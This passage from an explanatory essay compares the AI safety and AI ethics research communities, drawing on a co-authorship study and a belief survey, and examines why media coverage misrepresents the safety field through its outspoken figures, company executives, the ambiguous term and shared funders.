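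Sorting papers by keyword is also unreliable. In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the safety terms wrongly flagged 41.3% of the papers they should have rejected, and the ethics terms wrongly flagged 56%. The researchers added the language model for this reason, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions each agreed with it more than 90% of the time. But the model only decided which papers to keep, and the keywords still determined each paper's camp. "Loss of control" is on the safety list, while "meaningful human control" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list. A paper on regulating AI to prevent loss of control would therefore count as mixed, though few safety researchers would think that writing it meant working across a divide. The 51% may therefore overstate how many people work on both subjects.

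Roytburg and Miller acknowledge other limits. They left out journals, company reports and preprints, which excludes much of what the safety organisations publish. Co-authorship also can't show whether people read and use the other side's work.

Bristow and colleagues compare what people on each side of the quarrel believe, and call the two camps a "false binary". They accept that the camps have real differences. Safety researchers tend to think people will eventually be able to build AI systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers tend to think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Safety researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear most of the burdens. But both groups think AI companies don't take responsibility seriously, want strong regulation,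 and support many of the same policies.

They also point to security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians and people in poorer countries, who fit neither group's stereotype. They think traditional and social media exaggerate the conflict, and warn that people who often hear about two camps may start to behave as if they belonged to one. Yet they withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who had helped them because the topic was so sensitive, which suggests that the media didn't invent all of the hostility.

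The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Roytburg and Miller measured who works with whom, while Bristow and colleagues described what people think. People can agree on a good deal and still attend different conferences, apply to different funders and never write a paper together. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual.

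The two camps also disagree about priorities. Many ethics researchers think attention to extinction takes money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers sometimes reply that fixing biased algorithms is futile if uncontrollable AI is ignored. The ethics researchers' complaint is plausible for public attention, because newspapers and legislators can deal with only so much at once. It is less convincing for philanthropic money, because effective altruists who stopped worrying about AI would probably go back to funding malaria nets rather than research on hiring software.

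Engineers also complain that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model. But Bristow and colleagues point out that "aligned with human values" has the same problem, since people disagree about which humans and which values. Some technical work could serve both camps. For example, the interpretability methods that safety researchers use to look for deception could help ethics researchers audit an algorithm for bias.

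The quarrel is therefore a poor guide to which groups will take the same side politically. Ethics researchers and safety advocates both signed the MisAnthropic Statement, and consumer groups joined safety groups in asking the Senate for binding standards.

### Why the same mistakes recur

The most outspoken people in AI safety are rarely typical of the field. When Semafor introduced readers to the debate in March 2023, its example of an AI safety thinker was Yudkowsky, whom it called an "evangelist" and who had just written that stopping AI might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was, and still is, at one end of the field. A reporter on deadline can't describe seven groups, and a proposal to bomb data centres is more memorable than one for better evaluation methods. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September, according to Johnston, while few technical papers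 get even a thousandth as many.

Outsiders easily take what company executives such as Amodei or Altman say about safety as the field's position, because executives have press offices and their statements make news. But many members of the community think Amodei's company is making the danger worse. Sacks's cartel accusation is about what two companies asked for, and it hardly applies to MIRI or PauseAI, which want governments to stop those companies.

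The term "AI safety" can cause confusion. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compares it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but defines differently. A company can use the term for its chatbot's filters and a campaigner can use it for a worldwide ban, so a reader may assume that the two belong to the same movement.

Shared funding can mislead outside observers. Anyone can look up a grant, but finding out whether the recipient follows the funder's instructions takes much longer, so an outsider who learns that one foundation funds twenty organisations may conclude that they all have the same orders. Grants do show which kinds of work the funder likes, and an organisation that depends on one donor will probably think twice before offending it. But recipients often criticise one another in public, and a common funder doesn't show that they have a common plan.

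Insiders have made these mistakes easier to make. Justen says Anthropic tries to play down its links to effective altruism and LessWrong, although they are visible in its choice of trustees and its stated aim of maximising good outcomes for humanity in the long run. Some forum users have advised others not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. People usually leave it out to avoid a tedious argument about the movement's reputation. But when a journalist later discovers the connection, it looks like a secret, and an ordinary grant or friendship looks like evidence of a conspiracy.

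The same applies to people who defend the community. Alexander is right that AI safety isn't a corporate plot, but he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligence, so he isn't an outside observer. Justen published his guide in a personal capacity but still told readers at the top that Coefficient Giving funds his employer, so sceptical readers can decide how much to discount what he says.
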